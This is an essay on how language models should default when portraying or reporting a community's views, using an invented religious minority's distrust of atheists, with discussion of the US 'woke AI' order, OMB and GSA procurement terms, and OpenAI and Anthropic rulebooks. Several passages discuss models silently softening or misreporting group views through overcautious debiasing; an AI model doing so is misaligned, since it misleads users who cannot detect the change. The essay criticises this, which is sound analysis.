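A default is what a system does when the user has not said which voice they want. Someone who asks a model to translate a sermon, or to answer as a Baptist, has chosen an attributed voice. Someone who types "Can atheists be good parents?" into a chatbot on a church's website may want the model's own answer or the church's. Even users who ask for an attributed voice rarely say whether the model should soften hostile views, so developers have to decide. The US government, OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules that settle part of the question.

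### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order about the language models that federal agencies buy. It does not regulate models sold to the public. One of its examples, which resembles the Gemini episode, is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures.

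Agencies may buy only models developed in line with two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

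This exception is close to the distinction between a model speaking in its own voice and reporting or portraying someone else's views. A model would probably break the rule by volunteering the opinion that some community is bigoted, but not by voicing that community's opinions at a user's request. However, the exception permits attributed views without requiring them to be accurate. The first principle, truth-seeking, partly fills that gap. What group A's members think of group B is a factual question, so a softened answer would arguably violate that principle. It is harder to apply the principle to personas, because a user who asks a model to play a character is not obviously seeking "factual information or analysis".

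The order also singles out one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it calls a dogma. Its definition of DEI includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A faithful account of what a Black congregation thinks about the police may have to use the concept of systemic racism, because some members will explain their views that way. The exception allows this when the user has asked for the congregation's views. But a vendor afraid of losing a contract might train the model to avoid the concept, and the model would then misreport those views, much as an overcautious debiasing step makes a model misreport the views of a conservative congregation.

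### From the order to contracts

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued the guidance in December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, and the results of bias tests. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. OMB exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable.

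Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo also doesn't cover the accuracy of portraits. Its example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics and would not measure that accuracy.

Agencies have since turned the guidance into contract language, with different results. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 called compliance mandatory and gave buyers templates they can adapt to the context and risk of each purchase. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, softened its terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer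 bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The word "unsolicited" preserves much of the order's exception, since a user who asks for a translation of a hostile sermon has solicited its hostile content. The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause took effect on 19 October and covers chatbots, agents and document tools in which a language model is a material feature. A formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

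### The companies' rulebooks

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Care includes following relevant professional norms. If those norms include translators' codes of ethics, a model translating a preacher's insult should keep it as harsh as the original.

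The rules differ in how easily users can change them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that a user-level principle holds until the user explicitly overrides it, while a guideline can give way without an explicit instruction. The thezvi blog's list of rules from the February 2025 version includes two relevant user-level principles. In its own voice, the model was to "Assume an objective point of view", and when attributing views to others, it was to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. The list also included rules to comply with requests to transform sensitive content and to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups.

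The rule on transforming content would seem to cover translating a sermon, because the user supplies the text. A model playing a persona writes new sentences, so that case is closer to the rule on hateful content. OpenAI has since revised the document, but Mowshowitz found the newest version similar to the previous one in both philosophy and practice.

Under the new version, by Mowshowitz's account, a model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. On the church's website, it could give the church's teaching on atheist parents and then what research has found. The new version also warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. Quietly softening a portrait to spare the user's feelings would be a clear example.

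Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should stay close to neutral in its own voice. The constitution's honesty rules don't cover lines spoken in a role, though its principles on harm do. The honesty rules do cover Claude's own reports of other people's views, because these are sincere assertions about those people. If Claude knows that most members of A despise B but says in its own voice that they have "mixed feelings" about B, it has misled the user about A. The honesty rules therefore protect accuracy much better in reports than in role-play.

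Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. Rules may be easier for outsiders to check, while a model guided by character may handle unforeseen requests better. Both approaches protect the accuracy of factual answers more explicitly than the accuracy of first-person personas.

### Six defaults and four cases

To compare possible defaults, take an invented religious minority in which 40% of members distrust atheists. A model receives four requests:

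- A pollster asks it to simulate 1,000 members and say whether each would trust an atheist.
- A museum puts a chatbot on its website that speaks as a member of the community, and a visitor asks the character about atheists.
- A user wants an English translation of a sermon that contains the line "An atheist has no conscience".
- A user asks what members of the community think of atheists, and gives no other context.

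The table shows what six defaults would have the model do.

| Default | Simulated poll | Museum persona | Sermon | Bare question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral always | Splits the answers evenly | Avoids the subject | Softens the line | Answers that views vary |
| Faithful always | 40% distrust atheists | Voices the distrust and never leaves the role | Keeps the line | Gives the 40% and the reasons |
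| Neutral in own voice, faithful in attributed voice | 40% distrust atheists | Voices the distrust, but leaves the role if the visitor asks for the model's own view | Keeps the line | Gives the 40% and the reasons, without judging them |
| Faithful with a separate disclaimer | 40%, with one note on the whole data set | Voices the distrust, with a note outside the role | Keeps the line and adds a translator's note | Gives the 40%, then a note on the evidence |
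| Declining without data | Runs only if real members have answered similar questions | Leaves out opinions that nobody has measured | Keeps the line, since the text is the evidence | Gives the figure, or explains that none exists |
| The community sets the terms | Representatives approve the answers | Representatives approve the character | Representatives approve the wording | Gives the community's own statement |

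### Neutral always, or faithful always

Requiring the model to be neutral even when it reports someone else's words is easy to explain to the public, and it spares atheists an insult written by a machine. The best objection is that an attributed statement often has no neutral version. If the model translates the preacher's line as "Atheists may lack moral guidance", it favours the preacher, who will seem milder to English readers than to the congregation.

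An even split in the poll isn't neutral in effect either, because it overstates distrust by ten points and makes the community look more hostile than it is.

These errors harm the people who rely on the answer, who usually can't detect them. Those people often include atheists. An atheist couple considering a school run by the community, for example, would want to know what its preachers teach about atheists.

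Faithfulness in every voice handles the four cases well because in each one the user asks for somebody else's view. It fails when a user wants the model's own answer. Suppose the museum visitor then asks, "But is that true?" A model that only reproduces opinions has to answer as someone, so the developer would have to choose a population for it to copy. Pew found in 2023 that more Americans view atheists negatively than positively, so a model that copied American opinion would disparage atheists more often than it praised them. It would do this in its own voice, without telling the user that the opinion came from a survey. This would mostly harm atheists and anyone who mistook a common prejudice for a finding.

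### Separating the two voices

Under the third default, the model answers the four requests as it would under full faithfulness, but it can answer the visitor's follow-up differently. It can step out of the role and explain that research doesn't support the idea that atheists have no conscience. If the visitor asks a question of values, such as whether a believer should marry an atheist, it can set out the disagreement without taking a side.

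The best objection to this default is that attribution could excuse almost anything, including abuse of atheists requested in the voice of a believer. But the default permits attributed speech only if it matches what members of the group think. If 40% of the community distrusts atheists but hardly anyone wants to harm them, a violent tirade written "as a member" misrepresents the community. A developer can therefore refuse it to protect both the community and atheists.

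That limit doesn't help with a group whose members really do want to harm others. The developer then has to rely on a rule about harm, and should give harm as the reason for refusing. "Members call for violence against atheists, and this chatbot will not write their calls out" accurately reports what members say and withholds only the calls themselves.

A second difficulty is that the model still has to select which attributed facts to include. A workable rule is to include a hostile view when the user's question makes it relevant and apply the same test to every group. If a short description of the community mentions its distrust of atheists, a short description of atheists should mention their distrust of religious people if it is equally common.

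One character can't represent the 40% directly, but the museum's designers could write one who knows the community's disagreements: "My uncle wouldn't have an atheist in the house, but I've worked with two of them for years." This line conveys both attitudes without personally insulting the visitor. It also makes the character unusually reflective, but that distorts the community less than leaving out either attitude would.

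When this default goes wrong, it can harm both groups. Atheists encounter more hostile sentences than they would under a neutral rule. If the model's picture of the community is mistaken, a system presented as faithful will make the community appear hostile.

### Adding a disclaimer

A separate disclaimer, like a translator's note, lets the model object to a claim without altering it. Some models add one without being specifically told to. Zahraei and colleagues found that the open model Gemma 3 27B wrote a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer 24.4% of the time when given documents containing misinformation and hostile claims.

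The fourth default has a weakness: somebody has to decide which views get a note. Suppose a model adds one whenever a believer disparages atheists, but not when an atheist calls believers stupid. Each report could be accurate, but the pattern would still favour atheists. Developers can test for this by swapping the two groups in otherwise identical documents and comparing how many notes the model adds. A consistent rule would reserve notes for claims that evidence contradicts, such as "An atheist has no conscience" if the preacher means it literally.

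Federal contractors have another reason to be careful about adding disclaimers, because GSA's tests might count an unsolicited one as ideological content. A note citing psychological research would be easier to defend than one calling the preacher a bigot.

Each note is a small burden on readers, and the burden on the community is larger if notes cluster around its beliefs and make them look uniquely suspect. Notes are also impractical for some tasks. In the pollster's case, a thousand simulated answers with a disclaimer on each would be unusable, so a single statement should accompany the whole data set.

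### Declining without data

The fifth default bases a model's output about a group on what is known about that group. It would prevent the worst kind of simulated poll, in which a model substitutes a stereotype for missing evidence.

However, the communities with the least data are mostly small, poor or recently arrived, and a system that declined to describe them would make them less visible still. Its users might turn to a worse source, possibly one run by the community's opponents. The rule also needs a threshold, and any single number is arbitrary. The approximate 95% margin of error for a share p among n randomly chosen respondents is:

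±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 40% of 400 surveyed members express distrust, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. With 25 members, it is about 19 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 21% to 59%. That is too imprecise for a poll but still useful in conversation. A model could answer, "The only survey is very small, but it suggests that distrust is common and far from universal."

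So the strength of a claim should depend on the evidence. The model should give a pollster no more precision than the data support, and the museum's character should avoid subjects that real members haven't been asked about. The translation can go ahead because the model has the sermon itself. The same standard has to apply to flattering claims. If a model calls the community hospitable but declines to discuss distrust when the evidence for both is equally thin, it is softening the portrayal, and the lack of data doesn't justify the refusal.

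### Letting the community set the terms

The sixth default addresses the complaint that outsiders speak for people without their consent. It works least well for the sermon, because a preacher who speaks harshly to the congregation may prefer a gentle English version. A translator who let the preacher choose that version would be promoting the preacher rather than translating the sermon accurately.

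The main objection, that the community's leaders would decide for everyone else, applies to the other three cases too. When the leaders present one view as the community's, they harm members who disagree. They also harm users, who get an official statement instead of what members think, and they may harm atheists if they hide a hostility that affects them.

Consulting ordinary members is better, but they need real influence. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules, and acknowledges that the studies don't yet reflect broad perspectives. Pay can also distort the answers. Peter and Devlin cite research on data workers, who often work under heavy pressure and tend to give the answer they think the client expects instead of their own opinion. Community members who are paid to rate portraits of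 their group may likewise approve the polite one because they assume the developer wants it.

Communities have a better claim to control how a persona presents itself than what it says the evidence shows about them. Members could reasonably decide whether the museum's character should wear religious dress, which names and prayers would be offensive for a machine to say, or whether the museum should have a first-person character at all.

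Of the six defaults, the most defensible starting point is for the model to be neutral in its own voice and faithful in attributed voice. This lets it answer all four requests accurately without adopting the community's view of atheists. It works best combined with parts of the other defaults: a note when evidence contradicts a claim, a limit on what the model asserts from limited data, and a procedure for the community to correct errors. The strongest reason to reject it would be proof that attributed hostility harms a group about as much as direct hostility, which researchers have not yet tested for chatbots.

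### Purpose

Peter and Devlin argue that developers can't define safe operation for a model meant to suit every use, and that they should work out what a model owes people in each setting. They contrast a chatbot that advises voters with a video game character. A voter choosing between parties needs the chatbot to describe each party's position, even a harsh one on immigrants, in terms the party's supporters would accept, and to leave out its own preferences. A game character from an invented people can hold any prejudice the plot requires, because there is no real group to misrepresent. But accuracy matters again if the designers base that people closely on a real minority, because players may then learn something false about the minority.

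The official guidance also makes allowance for a system's purpose. OMB notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and that public-facing models may need more documentation.

In some professional work, a visible objection is a fault. Zahraei and colleagues give the example of software that extracts information from clinical notes, which should preserve the symptoms a patient reports even if they conflict with medical knowledge. The pollster likewise wants to know what members would answer, and comments on those answers would contaminate the data. On the church's website, by contrast, visitors would expect the church's view, given the site's purpose. A sensible answer there would begin "The church teaches that...", so that a visitor who wanted something else could tell whose view it was.

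### Audience

The museum has to assume that children and atheists will visit, so its character can describe distrust without using the crudest words, but a historian studying the community's sermons should get those words. Tone, detail and order can change with the reader, but the facts should not. If the model tells a believer "40% of members" and an atheist "some members", the atheist has received a worse answer because of who they are.

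Memory makes this harder to notice. The new Model Spec includes several pages on using what a model knows about a user from earlier conversations. By Mowshowitz's account, the model should not overgeneralise from this information or let it override the details of a request, but should work it in "silently or naturally" where possible. That is helpful when the model remembers that someone prefers short answers. But if it remembers that a user is an atheist and therefore leaves out the distrust, the user cannot tell that someone the model knew nothing about would have received a different answer.

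### The chance of correction

Errors people can see do less damage than errors they can't. Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 sermons to translate. The first refuses 100 and translates the rest accurately. The second softens 50 without saying so, and readers notice one case in ten. A developer who counted only errors would choose the second system, because it fails half as many users. But it leaves 45 users trusting a false translation, whereas everyone the first system fails knows that they need another translator.

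This is a reason to prefer an open refusal to a hidden change, but not to refuse often. It also suggests taking the most care where the output is hardest to check. Anyone with the original sermon can check a translation. A simulated poll may reach a newspaper as a single percentage that readers cannot check, so it needs a comparison with real respondents before publication. A persona's answers disappear when the visitor closes the page, but the museum could keep a sample, without identifying the visitors, and ask members of the community to review it.

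### What the user should be told

Under the US order, vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. A specification describes what the company wants the model to do, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Test results are better evidence of how a model behaves, especially if someone other than the vendor ran the tests.

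Neither kind of document helps much during a conversation, because a museum visitor won't look up a specification to find out whether the character has left something out. A few lines on the page would be enough to tell visitors that the character is invented, that its opinions come from a 2025 survey of 400 members, that it describes common attitudes towards atheists but won't repeat slurs, and that a panel including former members reviewed it. The page could also include a link for reporting errors. The museum can disclose the filter without publishing the list of blocked words, which would mainly help people trying to get around it.

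The other cases call for different disclosures. Anyone who publishes the simulated poll should label the figures as simulated wherever they appear, name the model, and report how far its answers differed from real members' answers to the same questions, where those are available. A translator's note should mark anything the model omitted or couldn't render. An answer to the bare question should give the source and date of the 40%.

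Members of the portrayed community have an interest in disclosure even if they never use the system. OMB's reporting channels are for users, so a believer who has never opened the museum's chatbot would have nothing to report. The museum could publish the character's typical answers on sensitive subjects, with the evidence for each. Believers and atheists could then read what visitors are hearing about them and object.
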